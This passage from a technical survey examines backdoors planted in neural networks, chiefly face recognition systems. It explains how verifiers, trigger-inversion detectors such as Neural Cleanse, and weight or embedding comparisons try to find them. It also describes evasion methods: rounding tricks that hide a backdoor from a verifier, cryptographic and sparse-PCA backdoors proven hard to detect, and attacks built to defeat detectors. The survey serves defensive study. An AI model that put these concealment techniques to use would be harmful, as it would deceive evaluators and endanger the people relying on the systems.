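Wurm's proof also depends on pixel values coming from a finite list. Suppose the only clause is "$u$ or not $u$", which is true for both permitted values, 0 and 1, so neither is a trigger. The network computes the truth of "$u$" as $2(u - \tfrac12)$ and of "not $u$" as $2(\tfrac12 - u)$, each limited to the range 0 to 1. If intermediate values were allowed, both would be zero at $u = \tfrac12$, so the clause would count as false and the network would output the target. Mid-grey would then be a trigger, although the original puzzle does not allow that value.

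With real-valued pixels, an attacker can therefore avoid choosing between yes and no, so the network no longer corresponds to the puzzle. The real-valued problem is still in $\Sigma_2^p$, but it is not known whether it is among the hardest problems in that class.

Pham and Sun let the patch pixels take any value between 0 and 1, so their proofs also cover the 256 levels of a real image file. But a trigger found with continuous values may stop working after rounding to permitted values. Wurm suggests that this could explain why trigger inversion sometimes reconstructs triggers that nobody planted. The example is weak support for that because it allows only black and white. With 256 levels, the grey nearest to the middle would also work as a trigger.

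### Guarantees that come from training

A supplier who controls the training can make proofs easier by using a method that keeps the network's bounds tight, such as DiffAI. Pham and Sun tested three convolutional networks of identical design. The check took an average of 195 minutes per target for the one with ordinary training and 111 minutes for one trained with DiffAI.

Such training usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories and resist slight changes to every pixel. One trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness range classified 83.5% of the images correctly, but the same design trained for 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly. The guarantee covers small changes across the image, so it does not cover a patch or a pair of glasses, which changes a few pixels completely.

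Randomised smoothing instead guarantees that a limited amount of poisoning in the training data cannot change a certified answer. The developer trains many networks, each with different random noise added to the training images, and the final answer is the one that most of them give. The noise makes a slightly poisoned training set look much like the clean one, so a small change can shift only a limited share of the votes. Suppose 80% of the networks identify a photograph as Alice and 15% as Bob, and the shift is at most 20 percentage points. Even in the worst case Alice leads by 60% to 35%, so the answer is certified. If the shift could be 35 points, Bob might win, and the answer would not be certified.

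According to Pham and Sun, an early version by Wang and colleagues in 2020 could certify only two-pixel triggers. It used a two-layer network with two possible answers and rounded every input value to 0 or 1. Wang's group concluded that existing smoothing methods had limited effect against backdoors. RAB, a later method, extends the approach. *CBD* (2023) instead certifies a backdoor detector. Even if a detector is guaranteed to catch backdoors of a certain kind, a network that passes may still contain a backdoor of another kind.

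A smoothing certificate shows that the network's answer for one photograph would have been the same without a limited amount of poisoning, but it does not show that the network has no trigger. The certificate can hold even for the honestly trained network that mistakes people in red sunglasses for the celebrity, because no poisoning caused the mistake. It also does not cover edits to the weights after training, such as those Zehavi and colleagues made. A buyer who receives only a finished network cannot obtain such a certificate, because it depends on how the supplier trained the network.

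### Rounding errors that hide a backdoor

A proof about a network usually treats its arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In the common 64-bit format, $10^{17} + 1 - 10^{17}$ gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while $10^{17} - 10^{17} + 1$ gives 1. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) used this difference to hide a backdoor from MIPVerify, a verifier that should in theory always reach the correct verdict.

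They added a switch to a digit classifier that made it return the next digit instead of the right one whenever the top left pixel was brighter than 5% of the maximum. The switch depended on a sum like the one above. The running network added the numbers in an order that gave 1, while the solver inside MIPVerify effectively got 0 and treated the switch as permanently off. When each pixel could change by up to 10% of the brightness range, MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images could be misclassified, the same figure as for the original classifier, although in fact all of them could be.

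Weights as large as $10^{17}$ would be obvious on inspection. But when the researchers spread the large weight over 20 or 50 layers in a simplified network with the same switch, the network still misled the verifier in more than 92% of tests. All three solvers they tried had this weakness. One was Gurobi, which Pham and Sun also use, so a "safe" verdict from their method may carry a similar risk of being wrong.

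Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence against this attack: randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The change upsets the exact cancellation that the switch depends on, and about half the time it permanently disables the backdoor. In a case where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify then exposed it for 98.3% of the test images. The evaluator should certify the altered network and the operator should use that same network, because the certificate is then valid whether or not the change disabled the backdoor.

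Proving that a network is safe under every small change to its weights is much harder than testing one random change. Wurm shows that the proof is a different type of mathematical problem, because unknown weights multiply one another from layer to layer, which makes the inequalities nonlinear. The usual verifiers cannot handle this just by treating the weights as extra unknowns.

Computing a proof at higher precision than the network runs at does not guarantee that the proof holds for the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that a verifier can bound the exact result correctly and still be wrong about the deployed network, because the network's rounding depends on the hardware and the order of the additions. Every verifier tested in the paper missed backdoors that exploit this difference.

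Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. In the 2026 competition, the winner gave one wrong or unsupported answer, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and nnenum, one of the two tools behind VPN, gave 58. These counts may be too low, because for most questions nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would catch errors in the verifier, but not differences between the network in the proof and the deployed one. To deal with those differences, *No Soundness in the Real World* suggests fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit that a proof can include.

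## Searching for a trigger that nobody specified

A proof covers only the triggers that somebody declared. An evaluator who cannot guess the attacker's trigger has to search for it. Anyone can confirm a trigger found this way by trying it on new faces, but finding nothing does not show that the network is clean, because the search may have missed a trigger.

### Random tests and complete lists

The simplest search is to run the network on many photographs and look for errors. Suppose it makes none on $n$ photographs drawn at random. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a flawless run would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

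$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The earlier figure of 30,000 photographs for a rate of one in 10,000 comes from this bound. But the bound holds only for photographs drawn in the same way as the test set. If nobody in the test population wears the trigger glasses, the network can make no errors on a test set of any size and still let every wearer through.

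Trying every possible trigger fails for a different reason. Take black-and-white patches of 5 by 5 pixels, which cover 0.2% of an aligned face image of 112 by 112 pixels. There are $2^{25}$ patterns and 108 × 108 positions, so the number of patches to try is

$$2^{25} \times 108^2 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{11}.$$

At 10,000 images a second, this takes about 450 days for a single face. Distinguishing a trigger from an adversarial example requires many faces, and 100 faces would take over 120 years.

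An evaluator with white-box access can calculate, for any image, how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower a given person's score. Trigger inversion uses these calculations to improve a random pattern in small steps. It is not guaranteed to find a trigger, because the steps can stop at a mediocre pattern, and Wurm's theorem suggests that no efficient method finds every trigger. The evaluator also has to check that the pattern still works after rounding to permitted pixel values.

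### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of trigger inversion that researchers still use for comparison. Suppose someone wants a single pattern that makes a network mistake everybody for Alice. In a clean network, the pattern must change a large part of the image, because other faces differ from hers in many ways. If a backdoor leads to Alice, a change no larger than the trigger is enough. The method looks for the smallest such pattern for each person the network can recognize, then checks whether one person's pattern is much smaller than the others.

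A pattern consists of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the original colour the pattern covers:

$$x'_i = (1-m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,\Delta_i.$$

For each candidate target $t$, the search minimises

$$\sum_{x} L\big(f(x'),t\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i.$$

The first term is small when the network classifies the altered images as $t$, and the second is the size of the mask in pixels. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the pattern still makes the network classify more than 99% of the images as $t$.

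An outlier test then compares the sizes. Suppose the smallest patterns for seven people cover 25, 90, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 98, and the median distance from it is 7. To get each person's index, the method divides their distance from the median by 1.4826 × 7, or about 10.4. This divisor replaces the standard deviation, which a few extreme values could distort. The person with 25 pixels gets an index of 73/10.4, or 7.0, and the one with 90 gets 0.8. The method flags anyone whose pattern is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

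Wang and colleagues tested four backdoored face classifiers, two of them made by other researchers. The search found the true target in all four and flagged nobody in the clean versions. The table gives the trigger sizes in pixels.

| Classifier | People | Planted trigger | Trigger found | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
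| VGG-Face with a square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| VGG-Face with a watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

Wrongly flagging 23 people is acceptable for an operator who only has to accept or reject the YouTube Face network, because the network does have a backdoor. An investigator would have 24 possible targets to check.

The test's false-alarm rate on other clean networks is uncertain. Wang and colleagues justify the limit of 2 by assuming that the sizes follow a bell curve, where about 2.3% of ordinary values fall that far below the middle. That would be 29 of the 1,283 people, but the test flagged nobody in the clean YouTube Face network, so the assumption does not fit. One clean network per task is too few to measure the rate directly.

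In the two VGG-Face networks, the search found triggers that were 6 and 11 times smaller than the planted ones and in a different part of the image. They still worked more than 97.5% of the time. A search can therefore find a way to activate the backdoor without finding the attacker's trigger. This is enough to reject the network, but a guard still wouldn't know what to look for.

The full search took 14.6 seconds per person on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the 100 most promising ones and 100 random ones for comparison. For the VGG-Face networks, the full search could take up to 17 days.

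### Triggers that the search overlooks

Neural Cleanse is best at finding a small trigger that always appears in the same place and works on anyone's face. Real sunglasses cover much of the face, and their position and colours vary between photographs. No single mask reproduces them exactly, and a large trigger does not stand out in a test for small ones. This helps explain why the physical triggers of Wenger and colleagues largely escaped detection.

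A backdoor may also work for only one impostor, and a search for a pattern that works on almost everybody's photographs would probably miss it. The evaluator could search for each pair of impostor and target separately, but 1,283 people form 1.6 million such pairs, which would take about 280 days at 14.6 seconds each.

A detector can also mistake a person with a distinctive face for the target of a backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) explains this with a simplified network in which each person's score is a weighted sum of features. The detector looks for the person with the highest achievable score. If the feature vector has length 1, that score equals the length of the person's weight vector. Suppose this length is 3 for most people and 5 for someone with a very distinctive face. The target's weight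 vector has a component of length 3 for their own face and a perpendicular component of length 2 for the trigger, so its length is $\sqrt{3^2+2^2} \approx 3.6$. The detector would flag the distinctive person and miss the target.

They solve this by allowing only features at right angles to those in the person's own photographs. The target's score is then 2, and everyone else's falls to 0. The separation is less clean in a real network. The method learns from a few photographs which internal features characterise each person, and penalises patterns that imitate them. Yang and colleagues added this penalty to Neural Cleanse and three other detectors and report better detection on small photographs and traffic signs. A face recognition operator could use it for people who have enrolled, since it needs clean photographs of every possible target.

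They also designed a harder attack to test detectors. Its poisoned training data include correctly labeled images of people who carry the trigger but are outside the chosen group of impostors. The network learns to ignore the trigger on these people, so an evaluator who tries the correct trigger on someone outside the group sees nothing unusual.

Other methods also search for triggers that are not patches. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes FeatureRE, which looks for a shared shift in the network's internal features, and UNICORN, which also learns what kind of transformation the trigger is. UNICORN can therefore reconstruct a trigger such as a colour filter, and its reconstructions worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack. However, an attack called GRASP changes how the network responds to images close to the triggered ones, so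 that searches by small steps miss the trigger. Some backdoors provably escape every efficient detector, as the next section explains.

### People who are not on a list

All these searches go through a list of names or categories, which an embedding network does not have. For people who have already enrolled, the evaluator can replace the name with the stored embedding $e_t$ and look for the smallest mask that brings other people's faces close to it:

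$$\sum_x \big(1-\cos(f(x'),e_t)\big) + \lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

At 14.6 seconds per person, searching a gallery of 12 million would take about five and a half years on one processor, and would not cover a target who enrols later.

An evaluator could also leave out the target and look for a pattern that brings the embeddings of different people close together, wherever they end up. This search would cover a trigger that gives every wearer the same identity, even if nobody with that identity has enrolled, but it would miss a trigger that works for only one impostor. It also produces one pattern size for the whole network instead of one per person, so the outlier test has nothing to compare it with. The evaluator would need clean networks to find out what size is normal.

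*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) comes closer to working on embedding networks than most detectors do. It examines image classifiers built on CLIP, a network that converts images and texts into comparable embeddings. It needs 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from outside the classifier's task. With 500 images, the success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell by 5–10%, and with 100 it fell by 50–60%. The method also detected backdoors in the part of CLIP that computes image embeddings. However, it still searches through a list of categories, and it failed on some datasets whose categories looked very similar. It may also struggle with faces, which resemble one another far more than most objects do.

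### From a pattern to a pair of sunglasses

Trigger inversion usually produces a patch of coloured pixels that no one could wear. Raj and colleagues use this patch as a clue to a real object. For a given target $t$, they first compute a pattern $v$ that makes the network answer $t$ when they add it to 200 clean photographs:

$$\min_v \;\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f(x+v),t\big) + \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(v) + \lambda_2 \lVert v\rVert_1.$$

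The last term keeps the pattern small. $\mathrm{TV}(v)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search prefers connected patches with few edges.

The program then takes each accessory in a collection and moves and resizes it on the image until it resembles the pattern as closely as possible. It pastes the resized accessory at the same position on test photographs. The accessories that most often make the network output $t$ rank highest.

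Raj and colleagues trained 50 face classifiers with one trigger object each and ten with two objects that had to appear together. The triggers were sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and fake moustaches in various colours. The search used 50 pictures from the web of similar but not identical objects, such as a different model of red sunglasses. For comparison, a brute-force search pasted every object onto the images in many positions and sizes. The table shows how often an object of the right type and colour was among the top five.

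| Test | Two-stage search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger object, 50 candidates | 74% | 56% |
| One trigger object, 151 candidates | 68% | 38% |
| Two trigger objects together | 20% | 0% |

The advantage grew with the size of the collection, which matters in practice because people wear far more than 50 kinds of things. When the two-stage search returned the wrong object, that object often still worked as a trigger. For the two-object triggers, the combinations it found rarely matched the attacker's, but they fooled the networks on 89% of the images on average.

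The collection of accessories is effectively a declared trigger class, so searching it cannot identify a tattoo or a facial expression as the trigger, even if the first stage detects traces of one.

Raj and colleagues also used the search to decide which of twenty networks, ten clean and ten backdoored, had a backdoor. They flagged a network if some object made it choose the same wrong person in more than 80% of images. This caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. At these rates, if one network in 100 had a planted backdoor, fewer than 2% of the flagged networks would have one.

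Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to accidental backdoors, which are still backdoors under a behavioural definition. Half of the honest suppliers would fail under that definition. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten clean networks, and those networks were small classifiers.

### Clean models for comparison

An evaluator can also compare the suspect network with clean ones, without searching for the trigger. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) compared the weights of clean and backdoored versions of FaceNet, a face recognition network. They retrained its last layers 30 times on a clean dataset of 10,575 people and 22 times on poisoned versions of that dataset, each with a different impostor, victim and trigger.

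They used 18 of the clean networks to learn what normal weights look like. The layer they examined has 512 × 1,792 weights, which they treated as 1,792 lists of 512 numbers. They compressed each list to 76 numbers and fitted a mixture of bell curves to the lists from all 18 networks. A suspect network scores low if its lists are improbable under this mixture. All 22 backdoored networks scored lower than every one of the 12 remaining clean networks.

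This perfect result comes from few networks. By the calculation at the start of this section, finding no false alarms among 12 clean networks is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to 22%. That limit also assumes a threshold fixed in advance, which Unnervik and Marcel did not set because they had too few networks.

The task was also easier than the one a buyer would face. All the networks started from the same published weights, and the researchers knew which layers the attack had changed. The *TrojAI* report notes that adding a backdoor to a pretrained model changes the weights only slightly, which in some ways makes the backdoor easier to detect by comparing weights. Unnervik and Marcel's method also requires the clean training data and enough computing power to train the reference networks. Someone who buys a network trained from scratch on private photographs does not have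 that data.

Even small differences in training can cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares a language model's weights with those of clean models. It initially flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling the weight changes to the size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in that test. An evaluator therefore needs reference models trained in several ways, or must at least know how the supplier trained the suspect model.

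A later method compares embeddings instead of weights. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, run two face recognition networks side by side on every photograph. The networks place the same face at different points, so a linear formula first translates the embedding $e_1$ of one network into the space of the other:

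$$\hat{e} = W e_1 + c.$$

They learn $W$ and $c$ from a public collection of about 70,000 unlabelled faces. The system raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between $\hat{e}$ and the second network's own embedding is low, because a trigger that makes one network match a face to the victim should have little effect on the other.

This method needs only black-box access to the two networks, with no list of people or training data. The tests paired FaceNet with either InsightFace, another face recognition network, or a second FaceNet. Each backdoor let one particular impostor pass as one particular victim. The first column of the table shows the share of ordinary photographs that raise an alarm. The operator chooses this share by setting the threshold.

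| False alarms on ordinary photographs | False alarms on photographs with a trigger, both networks clean | Missed triggers, one or both networks backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 14–91% |
| 1% | 0–4% | 1–49% |
| 5% | 13–31% | 0–13% |

At the strictest setting, a 1% false-alarm rate, the pair missed 22% of triggers on average, which is too many to be useful. At 5%, it missed few, but a gate with 10,000 travellers a day would stop about 500 honest ones.

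Neither network has to be clean. When the two had different backdoors, the pair missed only 2–4% of triggers at the 5% setting. To evade detection, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both. That is difficult if the networks come from unrelated suppliers, but much easier if both suppliers used the same poisoned photographs. The pair might also miss a pattern that fools many networks without a planted backdoor, such as the mask tested by Le Roux and colleagues.

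Pairing is more useful for protecting a gate in operation than for helping a buyer choose a network. The pair raises an alarm only when someone presents the trigger, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary faces learns nothing about the backdoor.

### What remains after a repair

A supplier who learns of a trigger can retrain the network to ignore it. Besides the two repair methods described earlier, Abad and colleagues tried the more direct one of retraining the network on images that carried the trigger but had correct labels. In most cases the original trigger then worked no more often than chance, but many alternative triggers they had computed beforehand remained highly effective.

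These alternatives push an image's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger. Abad and colleagues found that direction by comparing the network's average features with and without the trigger. In one network, moving the features of clean images 60% of the way along this direction raised the probability of the target label from about 7% to about 90%.

Retraining against the alternatives did not solve the problem either. On small photographs in ten categories, three of the four types of attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time after retraining.

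That figure probably overstates how much of the backdoor remained, because Abad and colleagues again fitted each alternative trigger to a single image. They allowed every pixel to change by up to an eighth of the brightness range. An ordinary adversarial attack with the same limit and no information about the backdoor succeeded 94–100% of the time on the backdoored networks before any repair. The main experiments did not include the same attacks on clean networks, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on a backdoor.

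Patterns that work on many faces are better evidence of alternative triggers. Examples include the small patches that Neural Cleanse found in the VGG-Face networks and the wrong accessories that worked for Raj and colleagues. An evaluator should therefore repeat the whole search after a repair.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of such detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020, and its final report appeared in January 2026. The organisers built 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors, and ran the competing teams' detectors on networks the teams had never seen. The rounds covered tasks ranging from traffic signs to language models, but none covered face recognition.

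The report measures detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored network higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In five rounds on image classification, the best trigger inversion methods reached between 0.86 and 0.93. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, according to the report, especially as models grew larger. Analysing the weights was faster and worked best on small models with a set of reference networks for comparison.

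These figures would probably be lower for a buyer's network. For each image round, the teams could tune their detectors on between 288 and 1,104 similar networks, each labelled as backdoored or clean. The report found that many detectors were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which suggests that the teams had adapted them to each round. No buyer of a face recognition system has hundreds of comparable labelled networks.

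The rounds on object detection are the most relevant to face recognition, since the first network in a face recognition system is an object detector for faces. The best methods reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93. One of them, ODSCAN, tries a trigger on many candidate boxes at once and continues only with the most promising ones. It took a few hundred seconds per network, while existing scanners took about 50 hours on average. Across 594 networks, its accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

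False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. In most of the first ten rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of clean networks. For one round on traffic signs, the organisers optimised patches against both clean and backdoored networks. Some of the patches reproduced a planted trigger. When those were excluded, success rates were similar for clean and backdoored networks, so a moderately effective patch is weak evidence of a planted backdoor.

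A filter called Ex-Ray tries to remove such false alarms. Suppose Alex and Brian differ only in their noses. Swapping the network's internal features for their noses makes it mistake each for the other. If a trigger that makes the network identify Alex as Brian acts through the same features, Ex-Ray treats it as a natural difference between them and dismisses it, even though Alex could still use it to pass as Brian. The filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

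Most TrojAI backdoors also had triggers that worked nearly every time. In one language model round, four detectors had separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly. The organisers then tested them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on answering questions about texts, less reliable triggers lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. These mixed results make it hard to predict how well a detector would find a weak trigger in a face recognition system. Such a trigger may still be enough for an attacker who can try a gate several times.

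## What the impossibility theorems rule out

For certain backdoors, there are proofs that no detector can succeed, including any built in the future. Each proof specifies what the detector receives, how much computation it may use and what it has to tell apart, so a limit on one kind of detector may not apply to another. None of the theorems was written for face recognition.

### Detection without assumptions about the attacker

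Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a statistical test. A coin flip decides how a network is trained. On heads, a developer trains it on $N$ samples from a clean distribution $P_0$. On tails, an attacker first replaces a share $\gamma$ of the samples with samples from another distribution, $P_b$. The detector receives the trained network and some extra clean samples, and must decide whether the coin landed heads or tails. A detector has error $\alpha$ if it is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$ for every permitted pair of distributions. Random guessing is wrong half the time.

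To make their result as strong as possible, they consider a detector with far more information than a buyer has. It is given the whole training set and the exact $P_0$, and lacks only $P_b$. They also require $P_0$ and $P_b$ to be very different. The total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, must be at least $1-\beta$ for some small $\beta$.

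Even so, if there are infinitely many possible samples, no detector is guaranteed to beat guessing. If there is a large but finite number $|X|$ of them, the training set must contain at least roughly

$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|X|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

samples before an error of $\alpha$ is possible.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are a million possible records, and clean data are equally likely to contain any of them. The attacker draws only from 1,000 records chosen in secret, so $\beta$ is 0.001. A few samples look equally random whether they are clean or come from the attacker. The detector can tell the difference only from repeated records, which become common in the attacker's data once the number of samples approaches the square root of 1,000. For an error of 10%, the formula requires at least 40 samples.

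Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum for common datasets, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

| Data | Possible samples | Training samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 10<sup>13.5</sup> | 10<sup>5</sup> |
| Census records | 10<sup>21.9</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Black-and-white digits | 2<sup>784</sup> | 10<sup>116</sup> |
| Colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels | 256<sup>3,072</sup> | 10<sup>3,697</sup> |

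For aligned face images of 112 by 112 pixels, the same formula gives about 10<sup>45,312</sup>.

Detection is possible when samples can take very few values. Pichler and colleagues prove that an error of $\alpha$ is achievable if

$$\alpha > 2|X|\exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{|X|^2}\right).$$

If the attacker replaces a tenth of the data and each sample has four possible values, 10,000 samples are enough for an error of 0.003%. If each sample is a single grey pixel with 256 levels, even an error of 10% requires 28 million samples by this formula.

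The theorem formally applies to face networks, but two features of the definition weaken it. First, the detector has to work for every possible clean distribution, including pure pixel noise, whereas real face photographs are a tiny, highly regular subset of possible images. Second, the definition depends on whether someone altered the data, even if the replaced samples don't plant a working trigger, so a detector can fail by missing a harmless change.

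In practice, a detector needs some assumption about the data or the attacker, such as a declared trigger class. In a toy example, the detector computed one statistic from 150 data points. An attacker who knew the statistic replaced half of the points without changing the statistic's distribution. The new points moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the standard test did not detect the change. Pichler and colleagues extend their result to detectors that judge a single input while the system is running. They also observe that almost all published defences were evaluated only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they flag clean ones.

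### Networks that no efficient test can tell apart

Pichler and colleagues' detector fails for lack of information, however much computing power it has. A different limit applies when the weights contain all the information but extracting it would take too long. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define this limit relative to an honest training algorithm. The attacker has a second algorithm that produces a network and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can flip the network's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

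A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the attacker's networks from honestly trained ones much better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the network, while white-box undetectability also covers tests that read every weight.

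For black-box access, the theorem applies to every training algorithm. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. The trigger is a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce, so a tester could query the network for years without finding one. Seeing other people's triggered images does not help anyone make a new one.

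Even someone who reads the weights cannot efficiently find an image on which the backdoored network gives a different output from the original. But they may notice that the network contains a signature checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it.

An evaluator who can only query a face network therefore cannot rule out such a backdoor. The backdoor is much more useful to an attacker who uploads image files than to one who stands in front of a camera. The signature depends on the rest of the image, so an attacker cannot print it on glasses in advance. A camera also changes the pixel values, although error-correcting codes could tolerate some of that noise. Because the pattern is different for every image, the network can also pass an accurate check for fixed patches.

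The white-box theorems cover only random-feature models, a narrow family. The first layer of these models consists of fixed random numbers, and the developer trains only the output layer. The attacker runs the honest algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. One version of the theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find two points that are close together. The other version assumes that it is hard to solve planted clique, the problem of finding a group of mutually connected nodes that someone has hidden in a random network.

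In the lattice version, the attacker makes the same small change to every input, so anyone who sees one image with and without the trigger can copy the change. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this version with up to 128 input values. But the hardness result concerns ever larger models, and nobody has established it at that size.

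Face embedding networks have many layers, and ordinary training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive such training, so their white-box theorems do not apply to real face networks.

### A backdoor in a pre-trained classifier

The attack by Choudhary and colleagues comes closer because it starts from an ordinary trained image classifier. It alters only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where it hides a weak signal in random noise. To find the signal, a detector has to solve a problem called sparse PCA. Given $t$ lists of $d$ random numbers each, it must decide between

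$$\mathcal N(0, I)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal N(0, I+\theta vv^{\top}).$$

The first distribution is pure noise. The second has slightly more variance, by $\theta$, along a secret direction $v$ that involves only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates. For a layer with 512 inputs, $k$ is set to 22, which gives about 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> ways to choose the coordinates. Some methods are better than trying them all, but no known efficient method works when $\theta$ is small enough.

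The theorem compares backdoored networks with reference networks, which have the same noise but no signal. The evaluator sees all the weights and knows how the attack works, but doesn't know the attacker's secret choices. A test's advantage is the difference between the share of backdoored networks and the share of reference networks that it flags. If sparse PCA is hard, the advantage of every efficient test approaches zero as the layers get wider. The theorem gives no rate for this decline, so it doesn't bound the advantage at any particular width.

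Choudhary and colleagues tried the attack on three types of network and three datasets: everyday objects, house numbers and traffic signs. The average success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6% across the nine combinations. They then ran three detectors described earlier on ten backdoored and ten reference networks for each combination. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged, of 90 | Reference networks flagged, of 90 | Mean advantage |
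|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage was 0.12, but this figure ignores the sign of each difference, so even a detector that guesses would score above zero. Neural Cleanse flagged slightly more reference networks than backdoored ones. UNICORN may have detected something, since a gap as large as 28 to 15 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. In two of the nine combinations, UNICORN's advantage was 0.50. This result is consistent with a theorem about ever wider layers, but it means the theorem may have little bearing on networks of this size.

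### Two objections to the comparison

The reference network is an unusual choice because suppliers have no obvious reason to add random noise to a finished network. Goldwasser and colleagues instead compare backdoored networks with the output of honest training, which is what an honest supplier delivers. An evaluator who could recognise the noise and rejected every network that had it would catch this attack every time, and the false alarms would be limited to networks that hardly anyone ships. An evaluator who had the original public model could compare its file with the supplied one.

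Choudhary and colleagues answer with their rule, discussed earlier, that a sound detector must treat networks with identical behaviour alike. But the original and reference networks here behave only approximately the same, agreeing on between 97.2% and 99.97% of test images, depending on the network type and dataset.

The second objection is that the backdoor lowers accuracy. The noise alone lowered it by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the complete attack lowered it by up to 9.1, from 94.3% to 85.2% on a house-number recognition task. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error is about two points, so an accuracy test would usually distinguish the backdoored network from the reference. This test is efficient, and the theorem is supposed to rule out every efficient test, so these networks are evidently too small, or the changes to them too large, for the theorem to apply.

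The objection is weaker for vision transformers, a more recent type of network, which lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points of accuracy. A buyer also has to know what accuracy to expect in order to notice a loss. An attacker can recover much of the loss, too. One extra round of training on about 500 clean images raised the accuracy of one type of network from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, while the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

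Many face embedding networks also end in a fully connected layer, so an attacker could try something similar there. The attack raises the score of one category, though, and an embedding network has no categories, so someone would have to adapt both the attack and the proof to place triggered faces near a chosen person's embedding. The trigger changes each pixel by up to 9% of the brightness range, which again suits an uploaded file better than a camera. Zehavi and colleagues edited the last layer of real face networks but did not prove that every efficient test would miss the change.

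### When unlimited computing does not help

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) drop the limit on the detector's computing power in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if honest training and the attacker's training produce almost the same distribution of networks. No test, however long it runs, can then do much better than guessing, because its advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions.

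The theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer multiplies the $n$ input values by a random matrix $A$ to produce a smaller number $m$ of values, and training never changes this matrix. The later layers may stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors. The inputs are whole numbers, as pixel values are. The greatest possible advantage is then about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For an aligned face image reduced to 512 values, this would be

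$$\sqrt{512/37{,}632}\approx 0.12.$$

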